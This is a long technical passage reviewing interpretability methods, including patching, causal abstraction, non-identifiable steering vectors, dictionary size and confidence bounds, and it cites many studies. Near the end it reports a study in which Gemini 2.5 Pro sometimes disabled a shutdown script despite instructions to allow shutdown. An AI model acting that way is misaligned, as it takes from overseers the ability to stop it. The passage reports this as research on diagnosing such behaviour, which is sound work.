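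Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the usual loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero for any token the model already predicts confidently, including the tokens that state the fact. Using a loss without that property and counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. On a separate benchmark, the new loss alone improved results on a retraining test by a factor of up to 4.9.

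Other retraining checks also favor attribution over plain text search, at least for finding influential examples. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports that removing the examples chosen by attribution methods changed a model's factual predictions the most. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result after retraining from scratch without the top 20, 50 or 100 examples, but for only four test texts.

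Even an accurate estimate applies only to the change it was built for. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, point out that removing a document, slightly changing its weight and replacing the whole data mixture are three different interventions. They warn that a successful change to the data doesn't confirm the explanation it was based on. Such a change also doesn't reveal the mechanism inside the new network, which someone would still have to study by patching.

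### The cost, and what small models can tell us

Each of Speck and Shepard's runs took 9.8 hours, or about 13 days for all 32 in sequence. Testing every row of their training data this way, with one seed and one run at a time, would take about 2,700 years. For each output the researcher wants to explain, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model once, and it estimates the effect of small changes to any of the data. A single retraining tests only one change to the data but shows its effect on every output.

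Even one extra training run of a current frontier model is a major expense, so the practical question is whether results from small models carry over to large ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) concludes that training data influences small and large models in consistent ways. Matlin and colleagues describe a supporting case in which researchers used a 160-million-parameter model to identify the tokens that made it produce toxic text. Suppressing those tokens during training reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to 1 billion parameters. However, all the models trained on the same text, so the case doesn't show that the findings would hold for new data.

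Other evidence gives less support for using small models to predict large ones. Biderman and colleagues cite earlier work that found partly trained versions of a large model to be better predictors of which passages it would memorize than fully trained smaller models were. In *Rewriting History*, edits moved accuracy in the same direction in both sizes of model, with one small exception, but by widely different amounts. Replacing keyword matches lowered MMLU accuracy by 14 points in the 1B model and 38 in the 7B model. The two experiments used different questions and different stretches of training, so model size may not explain the difference. Small models seem a reasonable guide to which data matter but a much weaker guide to how much they matter. A developer could test this by repeating a few of the most important edits on a late checkpoint of the large model.

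## Whether interventions can single out one explanation

Suppose a researcher had carried out every possible intervention on a network and recorded the results. The results would show what any particular activation does. To explain the network, the researcher would still have to choose a few meaningful variables, and two different choices can fit all the results.

A made-up network with three hidden neurons shows this. Its inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 0 or 1, the neurons copy them ($h_1 = a$, $h_2 = b$, $h_3 = c$), and the output is 1 if an odd number of the neurons are 1. One researcher proposes that the network first computes whether $a$ and $b$ differ, stores the result jointly in $h_1$ and $h_2$, and then compares it with $c$. Another proposes that it first computes whether $b$ and $c$ differ, stores the result jointly in $h_2$ and $h_3$, and then compares it with $a$. Each researcher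 tests their proposal by copying the values of the two neurons in it from a run on (1, 1, 1) into a run on (1, 0, 0).

| Neurons copied | Resulting state | Output | What the account predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0, because "$a$ and $b$ are equal" now meets $c = 0$ |
| $h_2$ and $h_3$ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, because "$b$ and $c$ are equal" now meets $a = 1$ |

Both predictions are right, as they would be for every other pair of inputs. Further interventions on these neurons can't distinguish between the two accounts, because both give the correct output for all eight states. However, the hidden layer holds a copy of the input and has not compared anything.

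### Causal abstraction

Such tests are based on the theory of causal abstraction. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if matching interventions on the two give matching results. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for interpretability, which should keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories unrelated to a network's internal workings.

The definition needs a map $\tau$ that translates each state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and a rule $\omega$ that translates interventions in the same way. Let $N^I(x)$ be the state of the network on input $x$ under intervention $I$, and let $A^{\omega(I)}(x)$ be the state of the algorithm under the matching intervention. The algorithm abstracts the network if

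$$\tau\big(N^I(x)\big) = A^{\omega(I)}(x)$$

for every input and every intervention that has a match. Intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement does not determine where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. Constructive abstraction, a stricter version that Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern introduced in 2019, divides the neurons into separate groups, one for each variable and one for any leftover neurons. Both accounts of the three-neuron network satisfy even this version, the first with the groups $\{h_1, h_2\}$ and $\{h_3\}$ and the second with $\{h_1\}$ and $\{h_2, h_3\}$.

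Neural networks often spread a concept over many neurons, so researchers use an invertible function, called an alignment map, to re-express the activations in new coordinates before dividing them into groups. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions to swap between runs, uses a rotation as its alignment map.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation and count how many passed the usual tests. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried both approaches that researchers use in practice.

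The first route is to find a circuit and then interpret it. A test of every possible circuit, with the rest of the network removed, found 85 that still gave all the right answers. The next step was to look for a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted the activations of each neuron in a circuit. Each circuit had 535.8 complete interpretations on average, or 45,543 in all.

The second route starts from an algorithm and looks for a place in the network where it might be running. Méloux and colleagues tested two of the 56 ways to write XOR within the network's depth. For each, they searched for groups of neurons whose activations they could swap between runs with exactly the results the algorithm predicts. They found such groups for both algorithms, in a total of 159 different placements.

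The 159 placements are stronger evidence than the 45,543 readings because the placements had already passed the intervention test. The readings only had to fit the activations on ordinary inputs, and changing hidden values might have eliminated many of them. The first route also counts two circuits as different if they differ by a single connection.

As the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates. A language model is far larger than these networks but also performs far more tasks, so the results don't show whether the effect of size or of tasks would be stronger.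 In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

With a sufficiently flexible alignment map, the test becomes empty. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. They make five assumptions:

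- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as texts do.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state in any layer.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The argument is roughly that each input produces a distinct hidden state, so the map can encode the value that each of the algorithm's variables would have for that input. After a swap, the coordinates combine values from two inputs, and the map has to turn this combination back into a hidden state. It can be defined to return any state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. The map therefore carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only turns the resulting state into an output.

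The theorem covers swaps between actual runs, the kind DAS uses. It shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps on Pythia language models, using the IOI task. Their algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the two names in a sentence followed the pattern ABAB or ABBA. The maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was almost perfectly accurate throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task around step 3,000.

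If only linear maps are allowed, an explanation can fail the test again. With a rotation, accuracy in the same model rose roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to 100% only at the end. In a small network that compared pairs of objects, rotations worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. This difference disappeared with flexible maps.

Using only linear maps assumes that networks store concepts along straight directions. A linear map will miss a concept stored any other way, so a failed test may mean that the proposed algorithm is wrong or that the map was too simple. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between a simple map that fits worse and a complex one that fits better. They find the linear results intuitively more believable but say they can't justify this formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own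 accuracy on the task, which suggests that these maps can also supply part of the answer.

### Linear maps can still join unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) confirms that suspicion. It considers a network in which one direction separates the inputs by some property and another direction changes the output, but the network never uses the first to set the second. A linear map can connect the two directions.

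In a made-up case, a model represents the subject of a sentence with two coordinates. The first is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. The second is −1 for every singular subject, and the model chooses a plural verb only if this coordinate is above zero. "The man" is then at (−1, −1) and "the woman" at (1, −1). Replacing the man's component along the diagonal with the woman's moves "the man" to (0, 0), which is on the boundary, and a swap along any other single direction raises the second coordinate no further. If the swap uses a linear map that can stretch distances, the step can be doubled, which moves the state to (1, 1) and makes the verb plural. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the model makes verbs agree with gender.

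The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation, with free stretching and skewing in two dimensions. In Pythia-1B, such a map let the experimenters use the subject's gender to control whether the verb was singular or plural, even though gender doesn't affect verb number in English. Nobody would propose this as an explanation of the model, so the success is harmless in itself. A second case is more troubling because the hypothesis was plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might store whether it needs to carry a one. If so, replacing that value with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The more flexible maps could produce this result reliably, but rotations could not.

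Yet when the experimenters deleted the two dimensions the map had found, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% before. The same kind of map could also use the carry value to change answers by amounts other than 10, which the hypothesis does not predict. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that later layers may have compensated for the deletion, but together the two findings are strong evidence against the carry interpretation. Sutter and colleagues also prove, under stricter conditions, that pure rotations can connect unrelated directions. Requiring the map to be linear therefore makes the test harder to pass by accident, but passing it is still not conclusive.

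### Steering vectors and dictionaries

Steering vectors are not unique either. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that a small push $v$ to the activations changes the logits by approximately $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations. If $Jv_0 = 0$ for some other vector $v_0$, then

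$$J(v + v_0) = Jv,$$

and the two pushes $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. They can even point in very different directions. The vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) have a cosine similarity of −0.6, but a layer that reads only the first coordinate responds identically to both.

The argument holds only for pushes small enough that curvature is negligible. $J$ also varies by prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have one on another.

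Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the prediction on two chat models and five traits, such as formality and politeness. They added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to each steering vector and used other models to score the resulting texts. Across ten random vectors per trait, the average difference in scores was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 limit under which they treat differences as negligible. In a larger test with 50 random directions per trait, the average exceeded this limit for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama, so the equivalence is only approximate. The test is also not demanding if the added vector is much shorter than the steering vector.

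They then compared two standard ways of finding a steering vector. One takes the difference between average activations, and the other the direction along which activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, but their scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The difference would also be small if neither vector changed the sentiment much, so the comparison needs a third condition without steering. The mathematical argument is more convincing than the measurements, and it is enough to show that successful steering does not identify a unique direction for a trait.

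Even the list of features can depend on the tool. Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder choose the size of its dictionary, the list of features from which it rebuilds each activation. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for the same layer of GPT-2 small. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checked whether the smaller one then reproduced the activations better. Some features, such as one for the phrase "make sure", improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Others made it worse because they repeated what the dictionary already contained.

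Larger dictionaries, however, can replace simple features with combinations of them. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features, one for each colour and shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary of nine can have a feature for every combination and so needs only one, and training rewards using as few features as possible. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, German and words beginning with "E", among others. These decompositions accounted for only 55% of the variation among the original features.

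The choice of dictionary affects what an intervention means. A researcher can switch off "blue" in a dictionary with six features, but in one with nine, no single feature corresponds to blue, and switching off "blue square" is a different experiment. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Several true descriptions at once

Different explanations of the same system can both be correct, as when a chemist and a physicist describe the same flame. The two accounts of the three-neuron network are compatible because both follow from a more detailed description in which each neuron copies one input. They become false only if someone adds that the hidden layer already computes the comparison.

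Méloux and colleagues anticipated this reply. They held the behavior and the type of explanation fixed so that the rival accounts would not just describe the system at different levels. They grant that science sometimes tolerates rival accounts even then. For example, two formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities and make identical predictions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also accepts that many alignment maps can connect the same two causal models, and it compares circuits using compressed versions of them.

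The reply works for accounts that all follow from one finer description, but it does not justify the flexible maps. A network with random weights that cannot do the IOI task passed the test perfectly, even though it does not run an algorithm for the task at any level of description.

### Simplicity and new interventions

A researcher could prefer the simplest explanation that passes, which rules out the most elaborate alignment maps. But Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. In the three-neuron network, the two accounts are equally simple because they differ only in which input comes last.

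Testing on new cases is more powerful if they differ enough from the training cases. The flexible maps for the IOI task worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names absent from training. Testing on new names exposes a map that has memorised its examples. The misleading maps in *Parasite Features*, however, also worked on held-out examples of the same kind as the training examples. Deleting the dimensions and asking for changes other than 10 revealed the problem because these interventions tested different consequences of the hypothesis.

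Researchers can also choose interventions specifically to eliminate rivals. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, describe a procedure for this:

1. List the candidate explanations that fit the ordinary data.
2. Find an intervention for which at least two of them predict different results, and carry it out.
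3. Discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no permitted intervention up to a chosen cost would separate the remaining candidates.

If the true explanation was on the list, all the remaining explanations now predict the same results as it does for every permitted intervention within that limit. Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this procedure on image classifiers that could have recognised digits by either shape or ink colour, which had always occurred together. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to establish what a network was responding to.

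The guarantee fails if the list of candidates omits the true explanation. In one test, the networks bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, and the procedure could then issue an invalid certificate. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of these certificates. More interventions can rule out wrong candidates, but they cannot add the true explanation to the list or separate two explanations that agree about everything.

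### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Some of the apparent variety may come from the search methods. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares circuits for rare and common words. In its copying task, a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and has to continue with D. The experimenters searched each of the five models three times, on fresh samples, for each of four word-frequency ranges and a mixture of all four, which gave 75 circuits.

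The circuits looked very different. In the largest model, two circuits for the same frequency range shared on average only 38.5% of the connections that appeared in either, and two circuits for different ranges shared 36.6%. But connections the search found for only one range improved performance on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as they did on their own conditions. In every model except the smallest, the connections common to most conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

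The experimenters checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small networks to use two different rules depending on a cue. The tests detected the difference in the six networks where direct ablation had confirmed separate components for the two rules. This makes the main result more credible, though it doesn't rule out differences between individual token positions or between features within a component. The circuits were also not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found with more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The experimenters attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

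Other tasks give the opposite result. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 136 pairs of variants of the same task, a circuit found on one variant often failed on the other. In some pairs neither circuit worked on the other's prompts, which is good evidence of different mechanisms. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-2 uses different circuits for IOI sentences depending on which name comes first. The name mover L9H9 does the same job in both cases but responds to different incoming signals.

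The amount of overlap between two circuits is a poor guide to whether they are two mechanisms or one. The pairs that failed in both directions had a median overlap of 45% among their most important connections, more than the 36.6% for different frequency ranges in the largest model of the copying study. The two studies measured overlap differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show why a researcher should run each circuit on the other's prompts before deciding.

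### When any working account will do

On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control what they need to. Someone who only wants a more polite chatbot, for example, may not care which of two equally effective steering vectors is the real one.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on the tested cases often does not carry over to new ones. They cite edits to a model's stored facts that stopped working when someone rephrased the question, and classifiers of internal activations that failed on new kinds of text. Similarly, the flexible IOI maps predicted the results of swaps almost perfectly but failed when the names changed. If several accounts fit the tests but disagree about new cases, whichever one we choose may be wrong about those cases.

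The objection doesn't apply to accounts that agree on every case that matters to the user. Choosing between the two accounts of the three-neuron network makes no practical difference while the network stays the same. The same is true of two steering vectors that differ only by a direction that has no effect on the later layers, although further training could make those layers respond to the difference.

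How far an explanation must be narrowed down therefore depends on its use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that sorting texts into two classes requires only coordinates in which a flat boundary can still separate the classes. Steering requires the right subspace for a concept but not the individual axes within it. Changing one stored fact without disturbing others requires the individual variable, so two accounts that place the fact in different parts of the network would imply different edits, even if both had predicted the result of every swap so far.

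## What a patching study must state to support a causal claim

To judge whether an explanation is narrow enough for their purpose, readers need to know which alternatives the experiments left open. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for this information in ten papers, including Wang and colleagues' paper on the IOI circuit. None had a section on identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence leaves only one answer. Six discussed some assumptions in passing, and four stated none. Of the ten papers, five treated a validation score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, as support for a causal claim, and three did so in part. The other two, including one by Makelov and colleagues, were critiques of such methods.

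Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the counts don't estimate how common the omission is. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again recorded no dedicated section. But they worked from titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, which would rarely reveal a section in the body of a paper, so the second audit adds very little to the first.

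The coders also disagreed a good deal. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.43 on whether a paper had used a validation score in place of an argument about identification, and 0.26 on whether it had disclosed its assumptions. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers had used a validation score in this way.

### Validation and identification

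A validation score measures the results of interventions. To identify an explanation, a patching study must also state why those results support it over its rivals. The flexible alignment maps that scored 100% on networks with random weights did not identify any explanation, despite their perfect scores.

Lin and Liu take their remedy from economics, where someone who claims that a training scheme raised wages has to explain why people who joined it are comparable with people who didn't. For activation patching they list three assumptions:

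- The chosen components account for every causal route to the behavior.
- The patch does not activate a route that is normally dormant.
- The metric captures the behavior in question.

They want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and what strategy identifies it. In the main text, authors should number the assumptions and give the evidence for each. Authors should also test each core assumption, or say what finding would count against it, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumption failed.

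Not every causal claim needs all three assumptions. A claim about the effect of copying L9H9's output into a corrupted run doesn't need the first two, because the researcher has produced both outcomes by running the network. The first matters for the claim that a set of heads is the whole mechanism, and the second for the claim that the network normally works this way. Attaching a standard list of assumptions to every paper would hide this difference. Lin and Liu recognise the danger of boilerplate and ask reviewers to look for substantive assumptions and real tests.

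### Naming the rivals that remain

Joshi and colleagues propose a shorter recipe. A study should name its estimand, the class of interventions it covers, and the equivalence class, meaning the explanations that those interventions can't tell apart. For the denoising experiment on L9H9, the three entries would be:

- **Estimand:** the average rise in the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" when the head takes its clean output and everything else in the prompt stays corrupted.
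- **Interventions:** replacing the whole output of this one head with its output on a matched prompt.
- **Explanations left open:** the head may write the name directly into the final scores, or later layers may read its output and write the name themselves. Other heads may or may not be able to do the same job.

The third entry is the hardest to fill in, but a researcher can work out part of it before looking at any outputs. Kadu and colleagues start from a declared set of hypotheses and record the internal states that the planned interventions reach. Two hypotheses are indistinguishable exactly when their predictions match at all of those states.

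Suppose again that component $B$ copies component $A$, and that both equal 1 on the clean prompt. Two researchers want to test whether the output equals $b$. Both patch one component at a time, but the first lets the rest recompute, while the second holds the other component at its clean value.

| State $(a, b)$ | Who reaches it | $b$ | $b + (a-1)(b-a)$ | $b + (a-1)(b-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
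| (1, 0) | Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | The one who lets $B$ recompute | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | The one who holds $B$ fixed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two researchers ran the same number of experiments, but each can rule out a rival explanation that the other cannot. "We patched both components" is therefore too vague a description, because it omits what happened to $B$ when $A$ changed.

Loose wording hides gaps between what a study claims and what its method supports. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and found that 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than the method allowed. A typical case was a patching result reported as "the circuit", which suggests that there is only one. The figure is rough because a language model did the main coding and ignored hedges such as "may". When seven models repeated the classification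 in a standard setup, the figure ranged from 34% to 66%.

Even within the paper's own materials, the coding guide counts the common verb "encodes" among the strongest causal claims, while the checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of mere association. According to the paper, its result concerns language and does not show that the findings are wrong. A writer who states the estimand explicitly doesn't have to rely on how readers understand the verb.

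### An error bar for every score

A score in a patching study is an average over inputs and interventions that someone chose. Asiaee makes both choices explicit by writing the score as

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\, I \sim \Pi}\,[\,Y(X, I)\,],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ is the distribution of interventions, and $Y$ is the result of one test, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

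Changing $\Pi$ can reverse a conclusion about whether a simplified network is faithful to the original. In one experiment, Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in a hidden layer. The test swapped some of these units' values between images and checked whether the original and simplified networks still gave the same answer. The best simplified network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

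The average also has a sampling error. If a researcher fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance and draws them independently, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the measured average lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\ln(2/\delta)$ is 3.689. A margin of ±0.05 then requires $3.689/0.005$, or 738 tests, and a margin of ±0.01 requires 18,445. Scanning many components requires more tests for each one, because some will score well by chance. To get a margin of ±0.05 for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at once, still with 95% confidence, a researcher can divide $\delta$ by 144, which requires 1,732 tests per head.

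These guarantees hold only if the researcher looks at the results once. Someone who checks after every hundred tests, and stops as soon as the interval lies above 0.90, has a new chance of error at each check and tends to stop when chance has pushed the estimate up. Asiaee replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. The simplest version divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points, giving the $n$th one a share of $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$. These shares add up to $\delta$, so the researcher can look at any time, but a margin of ±0.05 now requires more tests, about 4,170.

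A second version is much cheaper when the scores vary little. For every candidate value $m$ of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on whether the next score will be above or below $m$. After $n$ tests the capital is

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_t\,(Y_t - m)\big),$$

where the stake $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier results. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore discard any $m$ against which the gambler has reached 20. If every score were 0.97 and the gambler always staked the maximum of ½, the capital against 0.90 would grow by 3.5% per test and pass 20 after 88 tests.

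Asiaee applied both versions to IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small. The score was the share of the logit difference that returned when the circuit's clean outputs replaced the corrupted ones, clipped to between 0 and 1. The average score was between 0.959 and 0.972 for every circuit. After 2,000 tests, the simple version had a margin of about 0.070 and the betting version had one of about 0.005. For the 13-head circuit, the betting version needed 102 tests to establish a score of at least 0.90, while the simple version needed 1,875. The betting version established a score of at least 0.95 after 357 tests, a level the simple version did not reach within 2,000.

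The smallest circuit, consisting of only three name movers, scored 0.964. Such a score is expected from denoising, which favours late heads. The narrow margin makes the score reliable, but does not make the three heads a complete explanation. Asiaee likewise says that the method addresses estimation and leaves identification open.

Cutting off extreme values also changes the estimand. Scores of 0.5 and 1.5 average 1, but with a cut-off at 1 they average 0.75. The cut-off prevents a few enormous ratios from dominating the result, but it also hides cases where a circuit overshoots the full model.

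Researchers often want to focus their tests on interventions that seem likely to break an explanation. Weighting the results lets them do this without changing the estimand. If a kind of intervention makes up 1% of $\Pi$ but 10% of the tests, each of its results gets a weight of one tenth. Asiaee's trials showed no clear reduction in the number of tests needed, but the weighting keeps a deliberate search for failures from distorting the overall score.

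### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

Researchers can also test an explanation with experiments that its author has not yet run. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies this test at scale, using changes to prompts. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B described a short computer function, `randomNum(max, min)`, and in 26 of 30 replies it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. A possible explanation is that the names "max" and "min" misled the model. If so, renaming them should remove the error. With the names "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies.

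An AI agent found thousands of such behaviors and tested several edits for each. Karvonen and colleagues turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They kept claims as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. A second AI agent then judged each claim, either from the conversation alone or with a tool that reads the model's activations. A tool that explains the behavior should make these judgments more accurate.

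None of the three tools helped the agent judge 1,294 claims about Gemma. Its AUROC was 0.814 with only the conversation and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. Two other models in the agent's role also gained nothing, and one of them did much worse with two of the tools. One tool describes activations in words, but its descriptions explicitly linked the edited feature to the behavior for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit mattered. The agent mostly learned from them which concepts were present and had to guess which of those were causes.

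The test concerns explanations of behavior, and it excludes patching because an agent that could intervene might run the experiment it was supposed to predict. A patching study could still use the test's design. Before running new interventions, the researcher could write down what the circuit explanation predicts and what a reader would predict without it. Kadu and colleagues' cubic model of two IOI heads would have failed this comparison, since always predicting zero was far more accurate. The new interventions should include some for which the known rival explanations make different predictions.

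### The pragmatic objection

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should focus less on reverse-engineering networks and more on measurable progress on practical problems. They recommend choosing a proxy task, meaning a test on today's models that tracks a real safety goal, and trying the simplest methods first.

One of their examples involved no access to activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a setting that would shut it down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions were confusing it. They added a statement that shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model then always complied. Producing a circuit diagram would have taken far more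 work and might have added nothing.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed there but fail on the real goal. Nanda and colleagues had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to cope better with new kinds of data, but they mostly did not. Both groups cite this result, Nanda and colleagues to show the value of testing methods on tasks, and Joshi and colleagues to show that the training data had not determined which features would carry over. Nanda and colleagues also warn against trusting a proxy too far, giving the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now".

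A result can be useful without identifying a unique mechanism. A developer who wants Gemini to accept shutdown needs to know how the added instruction affects its behavior on the prompts it will receive, and that effect is a valid thing to estimate. The claim that the model resisted because it was confused is stronger, since the same result would follow if the model tended to resist shutdown unless an instruction explicitly outranked its task. Someone who relies on the confusion explanation in a different setting needs an experiment that separates the two explanations, such as one that removes the conflict between the task and the shutdown without adding the instruction.

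### Rewriting a claim about L9H9

A paper on the IOI task might say, "L9H9 is the head that GPT-2 small uses to produce the indirect object." "The head" implies that no other head does this, but L9H6 and L10H0 also have large denoising effects. "Uses" implies that the model depends on L9H9 in normal operation, but corrupting it there has little effect. "Produce" leaves out the earlier heads that determine which name L9H9 copies.

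Lin and Liu suggest keeping the claim about the circuit in Wang and colleagues' paper and listing the assumptions behind it, including that the circuit contains every route to the answer. That assumption looks false, because removing the heads outside the circuit also lowers the logit difference. When the evidence contradicts an assumption, it is better to narrow the claim than to list the assumption.

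The numbers also need margins. If the effect of L9H9 varied across prompt pairs with a standard deviation equal to its mean of 2.575, then 1,000 independent pairs would give a 95% margin of about ±0.16. A defensible version, to which the authors would add the measured margins, could read:

> We measured the causal effect of head L9H9's output in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Copying the output from the original sentence into a run on the same sentence with three unrelated names raised the indirect object's logit relative to the subject's by 2.575 on average. Copying in the opposite direction lowered it by 0.294. The head's output can therefore make the model favour the indirect object over the subject when the rest of the prompt favours neither, but the model keeps most of its preference when only this head is corrupted. Other heads have similar effects. These experiments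 do not show whether the head affects the logits directly or through later layers, and we have not tested other ways of changing the names.
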